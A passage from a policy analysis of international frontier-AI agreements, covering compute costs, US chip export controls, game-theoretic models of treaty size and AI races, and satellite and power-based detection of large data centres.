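Cost is not the only barrier to becoming a leading AI developer. Microsoft and Amazon own vast numbers of chips and run their own AI labs, but Epoch AI judges those labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. The two companies may simply have preferred to sell computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. That would not explain Meta's position. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) still described it as "spending big to try to catch up".

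A middle-sized state that tried to match OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would have to spend roughly as much on compute as it does on defence. In 2024 South Korea spent a little under $50 billion on its armed forces, France about $65 billion and Canada about $30 billion. The British government's whole research and development budget is roughly £20 billion a year, or about $27 billion.

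A state would not need to match all of OpenAI's spending on compute, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its roughly one billion users. If the split was the same in 2026, research and training cost about $25 billion, or around 1 per cent of Italy's annual output. Rich states have spent that much on wars and bank rescues. A state that only wanted to reproduce an existing model could spend even less, since the earlier estimate for all the research and development compute behind the example run was $3.5 billion to $8 billion.

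Cost rules out most states and nearly all start-ups, but probably not the ten or fifteen largest economies, at least for now. OpenAI's compute bill tripled between 2025 and 2026. If it tripled again, the research half alone would come to $75 billion in 2027, more than France's defence budget in 2024. A state would have to decide each year whether to keep up, while its existing hardware lost value.

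Buyers also have to compete for chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and it suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly responsible. Both had signed contracts for several gigawatts of future capacity. A government that entered the market late would have to wait like other customers, and it might have to pay a premium to get capacity sooner.

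Electricity seems a smaller obstacle for a state that wants only one model. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, 200,000 H100-equivalents need a little over 0.2 gigawatts, which many countries could supply. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, by comparison, could supply about 1.5 million American homes, and outside forecasts had OpenAI and Anthropic each reaching 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Electricity helps little without chips, however, and according to Xataka's account of Horinger, the bottleneck in China is chips, not power.

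Skilled staff are harder to plan for. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers very large pay packages to join Meta. Few public laboratories could match such offers, though some researchers might work for less on a national project.

The largest difference between a state and a company may be revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it raise money and sign contracts for more compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A government project would probably earn even less, and taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall. It would need some other justification, such as defence or independence from American suppliers. Such a project is therefore unlikely in ordinary times, but a government afraid of falling behind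 might fund one without expecting a commercial return.

### Export controls

The United States restricts who may buy advanced AI chips, regardless of how much they can pay. The Commerce Department began controlling these chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its authority extends to chips that depend on American technology but are made in foreign factories, including TSMC's in Taiwan. By 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

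China cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace those it is unable to buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

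The United States could narrow the gap by allowing more chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American officials have considered licences for the H200 since January 2026, but Tom's Hardware describes a standoff in which Chinese customers must use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. The Chinese government's wish to build up its own suppliers is therefore also a barrier to sales.

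Until late 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips that it was not allowed to import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts much of this renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The same limit applies to computing for companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s.

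That ceiling is very low. At 35 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the European Union's threshold. Pooled data centres count as a single site, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. A company might still rent smaller batches of chips in unconnected data centres. These would be of little use for a large training run but could be used for experiments, which take most of a developer's research compute.

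Enforcement depends on what suppliers learn about a data centre's customers. If the operator will not provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and operators already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. It is too early to say how well this works. Before the rule existed, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's remote access to foreign chips would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

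Controls on physical chip exports have raised China's costs and slowed its growth without cutting it off. The median estimate of smuggled chips is slightly more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. But vendors in China sold many of them in batches of a few hundred or a few thousand, so no single hidden frontier developer has them all.

The new rule is less strict for middle-sized states but still significant. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), data centres in allied countries can continue to buy American chips if they do not sell too much computing to restricted companies. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the parties report monthly. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in deals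 between approved companies. Singapore is on the list even though it signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led statement on chip supply chains.

American policy on these states has also been hard to predict. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced national caps on computing power for a "middle tier" of countries that included India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). The government never enforced the caps, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished them. A country planning a frontier programme over five or ten years would have to guess what several American administrations will decide. The United States can thus keep the number of capable states small or let it grow, at least among those that depend on its technology.

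### Whether the circle is closing

The rise in the hyperscalers' share since early 2024 suggests that ownership of compute is becoming more concentrated, and its use may be too. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute between them, and their compute and the world's stock keep growing at those rates. The two companies would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 per cent within five.

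Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers in the table above were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, so the five were using about 38 per cent of operating compute. This assumes that chips take three months to go into service. If they take six, only about 12 million were in operation, and the five were using roughly half.

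The remaining compute is already in use, and newcomers could not easily get it. Google and Meta own much of it and use it to recommend videos and advertisements, and Google also rents some out. The rest runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models and AI for fields such as biology. A buyer who offered enough could still rent some of the remaining compute.

Anthropic has shown how quickly a developer can get compute by renting it. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A rich state or large company could in principle have signed the same contract and gained enough compute for a frontier run without building anything. The deal is good evidence that compute can be transferred between developers, but only weak evidence that new developers will get it, because Anthropic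 and SpaceXAI were both already among the five leading developers.

Forecasts of the number of large models seem to be clearer evidence that more actors will be able to build frontier AI. Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025. Their median forecast was 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 45 to 148. To make this forecast, they projected the total compute for AI, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

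Eighty-one models could come from far fewer than 81 developers. Nine companies that each released three such models a year would produce that many in three years, as would 27 companies that each released one a year. The number of developers makes a large difference to an agreement, because one developer can answer for all its models.

Kumar and Manning's method includes an assumption about the number of developers. They had to choose what share of the year's training compute the largest run would use. If it used half, at most two developers could train at that scale, but if it used 5 per cent, as many as twenty could. They expected more companies to train at the largest scale, so they gave more weight to the smaller shares. Their forecast is therefore not independent evidence that the number of frontier developers will grow, since they partly assumed it.

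The number of companies that can pay also depends on the threshold. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million, and by the end of 2028 it would cost about $70 million if chips keep improving at the current rate. Many companies could afford that, but the model would be far from the frontier. When Kumar and Manning counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, the median stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. An agreement with a fixed threshold would therefore have to cover more models every year, and probably more companies. If the threshold rose with the largest run, the number of models would stay about the same, but the agreement would stop covering capabilities it once covered.

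## How the number of parties affects an agreement

An agreement on frontier AI could begin with very few parties, since the United States and China together host most of the world's AI compute. Economists and political scientists have long argued that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. Their research, which is mostly about trade, pollution and arms rather than AI, supports this claim only under certain conditions, and some of it suggests that two rivals find it especially hard to cooperate.

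### Why fewer parties should help

Olson's classic *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that small groups are better than large ones at providing collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for them. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth 60 to a group as a whole. If the group has three equal members, each gains 20 and would pay for the measure alone. If it has thirty, each gains only 2 and would rather wait for someone else to pay, which economists call free riding. Olson also argues that unequal groups do better than equal ones because the largest member has the most to gain, although it then pays more than its share.

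This reasoning applies well to something like research into inspection methods, which the United States could fund alone. It applies less well to a limit on training, because a state that holds back may let another overtake it. Olson described a similar problem with cartels. When firms agree to sell less to keep prices up, a single firm outside the cartel can expand its sales and take the whole benefit. Nearly every firm therefore has to join, and any one of them can demand most of the gain in return for joining. If a holdout could use a pause in AI development to take the lead, each capable state would have the same bargaining power. Leaving one out would then be risky, even though each added party would make an agreement harder to reach.

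*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives three reasons why cooperation gets harder as the number of states rises. First, negotiation takes more effort. In the Cuban missile crisis two governments had to find a common interest, whereas in 1914 several had to, and they failed. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a state that is impatient, weak at home or unable to tell whether the others are complying. Third, retaliation becomes less precise. If one of two parties cheats, the other can resume the forbidden activity and hurt only the cheater. If there are twenty parties, doing so also hurts the eighteen that complied, and they may then retaliate too.

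Violations are also easier to attribute when there are few parties. If only two states can train a frontier model and one finds evidence of a prohibited model, it knows the other trained it.

The risk of a breach grows with the number of parties. If each of n parties independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

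| Parties | Chance of at least one defection in a year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

If each party independently has a 5 per cent chance of defecting each year, the chance that at least one defects within a year is about 10 per cent with two parties and 64 per cent with twenty. Twenty parties would be as reliable as two only if each had about a 0.5 per cent chance of defecting per year. The length of the agreement matters as much as the number of parties. With two parties, the chance of a defection also reaches 64 per cent after ten years, because each has had ten opportunities to defect.

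The calculation assumes that parties decide independently, but governments react to the same events, so a technical breakthrough might tempt all of them to defect at once. If they always acted alike, the chance of a defection would stay at 5 per cent for any number of parties, but they would all defect together. Governments also react to each other. A state that expects one of nineteen others to cheat has more reason to cheat first, so each party's 5 per cent chance of defecting would rise as more parties joined. The calculation also counts every defection equally, although a breach by a state with a few thousand chips would matter far less than one by the United States or China.

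Larger groups also do not always fail in practice. In *The Paradox of Group Size*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) defended empirical findings that conflict with Olson's claim, arguing that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. They wrote about collective action in general, not treaties, but their point about resources applies to treaties too. Adding Taiwan and the Netherlands to an AI agreement would give its parties much more control over the supply of chips. Oye likewise accepted that a smaller group usually achieves less, and that outsiders may try to undermine it. He gave the example of an embargo on strategic technology, which a single outside supplier can defeat.

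### How many parties can hold an agreement together

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or keep to it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) derives how many states can belong to such a treaty.

In the simplest version of his model, a state that restrains itself pays a cost c, and its restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit b. If z states restrain themselves, the payoffs are:

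a state that does not restrain itself gets bz

a state that restrains itself gets bz − c

Because b is smaller than c, no state would restrain itself alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Treaty members, however, decide together. If all k members restrain themselves, each gets kb − c instead of nothing, so restraint is worthwhile once kb is at least c.

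Take c = 2.5 and b = 1. Two members would each lose 0.5 by restraining themselves, so they do not bother. Larger treaties work out as follows:

| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two would give up | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3, because the other three would carry on | No |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4, because the other four would carry on | No |

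A coalition of three holds together because each member is indispensable. A fourth state is not needed, and it does better outside, where it gets 3 from the members' restraint, than inside, where it gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The same holds for every later state, since joining always costs it 2.5 and adds only 1 to what it would have received anyway. The only stable coalition therefore has k members, where k is the smallest whole number for which kb is at least c.

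An agreement with three members includes every state if there are only three. If there are thirty, the other 27 benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves, and the total gain is 82.5, a tenth of the 825 that all thirty would gain if they all restrained themselves.

A greater benefit from restraint can make the coalition smaller. If the benefit b rises to 1.5, two states gain enough to cooperate without a third, which then prefers to stay out. In Barrett's opposite case, with a cost c of 149 and b = 1, 150 states cooperate, but each gains only 1 by doing so. In his model, very large groups sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

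In Barrett's analysis, the limit with the numbers above is still three when states deal with each other for years and can punish a defector later. In theory, a threat to abandon restraint permanently can keep any number of states cooperating if they care enough about the future. Barrett argues that the others would not carry out this threat, because they could always meet again and agree to resume. He considers a milder punishment, in which the others drop their restraint for one round while the defector makes amends by restraining itself. Each punisher gets 1 in that round. In a group of three, resuming full cooperation at once would give each punisher only 0.5, so they go through with the punishment. In a group of four, it would give each 1.5, so they forgive the defector, and a state thinking of defecting can count on that.

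The evidence for the model's exact predictions is weak. Experimenters who tried to reproduce its assumptions in a laboratory found very little support for the prediction that the number of cooperating parties does not depend on the size of the group. The model also treats all states as identical, although the United States and Brazil, for example, are in different positions in AI. Differences between states may not do much to increase the number of parties, though. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled countries that suffer unequally from pollution and found that this inequality did not enlarge the stable coalition.

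Members can get more states to join by putting outsiders at a disadvantage. In the example, a state that joins loses 1.5 on balance, so all thirty would join if each would lose more than that by being excluded. According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer deterred free riding by restricting trade with outsiders. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to states that did not join. This would put pressure on most middle-sized states, which have no other source. It would work less well against China, which already faces such restrictions and is building up its own suppliers.

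The model is probably too optimistic about AI, because its outsiders benefit from the members' restraint but never use it to overtake them. It may also be too pessimistic in assuming that a state never benefits from holding back alone. A government that thought its own next AI system was seriously dangerous would have reason to hold back without a treaty.

### Why two rivals may find it hardest

States often care how much they gain compared with others, especially when a rival could turn an advantage into military power. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

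Suppose a deal gives one state 5 and another 3. If they are the only two states and care only about their relative position, the second refuses because it would fall behind by 2. No deal can satisfy both, because one side's relative gain is the other's loss. Now suppose there are ten states, each comparing itself with the average of the others, and the other eight gain nothing from the deal. The second state gains 3 while the other nine gain an average of about 0.6, so it accepts.

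Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes the claim about larger numbers of states, which he thinks depends on two inaccurate assumptions. His objection doesn't affect the two-state case, which is the one that resembles the United States and China. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, ties concern about relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to fixed preferences, so how strongly the two countries would care depends on their circumstances. A somewhat unequal agreement would be tolerable if neither could use a lead in AI to coerce the other, but even a small difference might be too much if either could.

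A state that is ahead may not want an agreement on equal terms. Suppose that the winner of a race gets 100 and the loser nothing, and that racing carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. An agreement avoids the disaster and gives each side 50. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 64 from the race (0.8 × 0.8 × 100), so it rejects the agreement. The follower expects 16 and would sign. With these numbers, the leader accepts equal terms only if its chance of winning is below 62.5 per cent. A leader certain of a lasting advantage has no reason to accept limits unless it thinks the risk of disaster is at least a half.

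Unequal terms could satisfy both sides, for instance by letting the leader keep more chips than the follower. The race is worth 80 to the two sides together and the agreement is worth 100, so both are better off under any division that gives the leader between 64 and 84. A group of two has an advantage here. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, points out that two states with full information and the ability to commit always have some deal that both prefer to war, and shows that with three states there may be none.

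Both conditions are hard to meet in AI. If each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 from the race, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. Commitment is also difficult, because the follower may catch up under the agreement and then demand better terms, or the leader may use its head start to break out of the agreement.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even a very large shared danger need not lead the front-runner to negotiate. In its model of the race to artificial general intelligence, players race if the winner's advantage is large, however large the catastrophe might be. The reasoning is easiest to see for a state that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway. That state faces the disaster whether or not it deploys its own system, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

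This is a strong argument against expecting restraint without an agreement, but a weaker one against an enforceable agreement. If both sides can stop together, the danger again affects their decision whether to race. In the example above, a 40 per cent chance of disaster would reduce the leader's expected gain from racing to 48, so the leader would accept equal terms.

Some writers deny that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so the disagreement is largely about how dangerous advanced AI is and how long a lead would last. A negotiation depends on what the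 governments themselves believe about both questions.

### What happens if they race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with no agreement. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

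Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill decides the race when the parameter μ is large, but a team gains a lot by cutting corners on safety when μ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Against this, the team adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because it might have won anyway. The two effects balance when:

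s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if μ is at least e × n. The paper gives further formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

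More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. This can reverse when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. This exception is minor. At half the enmity, for example, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has already fallen to about 5 per cent.

Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. The formula for s depends on enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) only through their product, so halving either one reduces the danger by the same amount. For example, two teams face the same danger as four teams that each mind half as much who wins.

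Knowing how capable rivals are can also increase the danger. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, whereas a leader that is far ahead can be more careful. Arms control depends on transparency, but inspections that revealed how close the rivals were could make a race more dangerous if the agreement later broke down. Yet in the bargaining example above, the same knowledge would help, because two sides that agreed on who was ahead could not both expect to win. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If suitable methods exist, inspectors could partly avoid the problem by reporting only whether each side had kept within its limits, and not how good its models were.

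The model shows whether these factors raise or lower the risk, but it cannot estimate how large the risk actually is. It assumes that teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to events. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster would affect all teams equally. A government that expected its rival to suffer most from an accident would be less cautious than the model implies.

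### Governments and their companies

Most of these theories treat a state as a single actor, but in an AI agreement each government would have to bind the companies that own the chips and train the models. Oye thought this kind of control was as important to cooperation as detecting violations, because a government must be able to change its own policy to reward a rival's restraint. He observed that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling weapons, even in response to a rival's actions.

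A government can pass a law that binds its companies and enforce it in court, which no party to a treaty can do to another. Barrett limits his theory to states partly because firms can sign contracts that courts will uphold. The small number of companies also helps, since a regulator could closely follow the eight American companies that lead in developing models or owning chips.

Olson's logic also explains why those companies could resist a limit. Each would bear a large share of the cost, so each has good reason to lobby against it, even alone. The benefit of lower risk is spread over hundreds of millions of citizens, few of whom gain enough to campaign for it. Long-term contracts for computing give the companies another reason to resist. For example, a limit that stopped Anthropic's revenue from growing could bankrupt the company and hurt its lenders, as well as Broadcom and Google.

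Leading developers might support some limits, such as rules that preserved their positions and made it harder for newcomers to catch up. Olson noted that firms competing for the same customers often unite to ask a government for a tariff or lower taxes. A government could win the leading developers' consent by offering such rules, but companies further behind would then have the strongest reason to object or cheat.

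The earlier arithmetic applies to companies as well as states. If each of the eight companies had an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the rules in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 34 per cent. If strict enforcement cut each company's chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 8 per cent. After a breach, the other state would still have to decide whether the company's government had failed to stop it or had quietly allowed it. An agreement between two governments is therefore as simple as it looks only if both firmly control their companies.

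### Conditions besides small numbers

For a small group to hold together, its leader has to prefer the agreed terms to racing, outsiders must be unable to exploit the members' restraint, and governments have to control their companies. The members also need to discover a breach while they can still punish it. Leaving aside that people value the future less than the present, cheating does not pay if:

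monthly gain from cheating × months before discovery < monthly loss afterwards × months the loss lasts

Having few parties helps mainly by making a cheater easier to identify. The agreement also depends on whether the other parties can still impose a loss on the cheater. If a few months of secret training gave a state a lead that nobody could reverse, it would have no loss to fear, and even two parties could not keep an agreement. If leads in AI are temporary, as they have often been so far, the threat of retaliation is a much stronger deterrent.

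Oye suggested dividing an agreement into small steps, so that no party gains much by cheating on any one step. Two states might first pause construction at a few sites, for example, and limit training runs only after each had checked the other's sites. These steps take time, and the technology keeps advancing in the meantime.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but they also have a reason to bargain harder and delay because they expect to live with the terms for longer. If the United States and China thought that a limit on chips would fix their relative strength for decades, they might spend years arguing over the numbers.

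The parties would also cooperate more easily if they knew where the danger began. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes how a known threshold for catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each large emitter wants to cut emissions as long as enough others do. When the threshold is uncertain, the prisoner's dilemma returns, and people in experiments were unlikely to cooperate. Negotiators can write a compute threshold into an AI treaty, but nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic model would need, so each government could persuade itself that one more training run would be safe.

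## Detecting large data centres and counting chips

A party gains from cheating on a limit only if the others take too long to notice. The others can look for the data centres where a rival trains large models, which they can do without the rival's permission, or they can count AI chips and track where each one goes. Counting chips requires help from chipmakers, but it can cover chips in a building of any size.

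### Recognising a data centre from above

Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors. Epoch AI finds data centres with satellite images, permits and news reports. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, together with rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. A warehouse can be the same size and shape but lacks this equipment.

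The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's analysts count the units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networks

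The overhead exists because the cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The flow of cooling water given in a permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical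 as computing equipment uses more power in the same space.

Chips are harder to estimate than power, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while the power of its computing equipment rises only from 237 to 395 megawatts. An observer who relied on cooling alone would mistake this 4.5-fold growth in computing capacity for 1.7-fold growth.

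Satellite images are particularly good for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame did not seem close to complete until August. According to the study, ordinary daylight images are much less useful for finding a data centre at an unknown location, or for telling what a finished one is doing.

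A few visible signs suggest that a site is running, though they don't show what its chips are calculating. Epoch AI concluded that the first building at Huawei's Horinger site was in operation by June 2025, partly because moving fans had left coloured smears in the image. Later pictures showed water vapour above the cooling towers and, at another building, parked cars.

Infrared cameras may also help detect data centres, since heat is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research, so there is little public evidence yet of how well it works.

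The database run by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, is the best public test of how much outsiders can find without spies or legal powers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the first 13 sites, all American, which held about 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered by late 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

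The test was in some ways easy, because most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments publish permits, and because companies or journalists had often announced the sites already. The other half is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, and many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute.

### How much warning construction gives

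Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible clearing of land. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time for installing equipment. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in the database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. At Horinger, workers began clearing land 20 months before the first building came into use.

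Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, so a foreign government would probably notice a new large site at least a year before it was ready. A smaller data centre might go into an existing building, so there would be no land clearing to see. Watching for construction also gives no warning of a training run at an existing site. The largest sites can handle increasingly large runs, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

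### How large a run has to be before satellites can reveal it

At 35 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would take about 37,000 chips. The chips use up to 700 watts each, or 26 megawatts in total, but servers, networks and cooling need power too. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per chip. The Federation of American Scientists lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's assumed overheads imply 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. The run would therefore need roughly 40 to 60 megawatts, probably nearer the top of that range.

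| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 370 | 0.4–0.6 MW | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3,700 | 4–6 MW | $16 million |
| 10²⁶ | 37,000 | 40–60 MW | $160 million |
| 10²⁷ | 370,000 | 400–600 MW | $1.6 billion |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more. Above roughly that size, large cooling towers make economic sense, and they look out of place on a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Satellites should therefore be able to detect the site of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They would probably miss the site of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the European Union's threshold, and almost certainly that of a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

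The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but none of the operators in the study were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not completely rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to keep secret.

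Draft treaties have proposed outright bans on training runs, starting at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could provide much of the verification for a ban starting at 10²⁷ FLOP but would hardly help verify one starting at 10²⁴.

The boundary also depends on how long a run lasts. A site with 10,000 H100s, at the edge of what satellites can reveal, would take about eleven months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. More efficient chips also need less power and cooling for the same computing capacity. At Omaha's present ratio of power to computing, 37,000 H100-equivalents need about 44 megawatts before cooling, and at the ratio projected for 2028 they would need 16 megawatts. At Horinger's ratio they need 78 megawatts, so a site with Huawei's chips is easier to spot than an American one with the same computing capacity. If satellite detection gets no better, the largest run that fits below 10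 megawatts will grow each year, and algorithmic progress will make those runs more capable.

### Power records, insiders and purchases

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a state can use without the suspect's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It classes all five as national technical means, though in arms control the term usually covers only technology, such as the satellites, missile-tracking radar and nuclear-test sensors that Baker describes.

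Energy monitoring works because a data centre draws nearly the same power around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. This overlap matters less when there are few candidates to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Even if that is an undercount, as they suspect, inspectors could plausibly check them all. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, among millions of other commercial customers of similar size.

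Utilities hold the electricity records, so a foreign government would need their cooperation or espionage to get them. Energy monitoring therefore depends more on the suspect state than satellite monitoring does.

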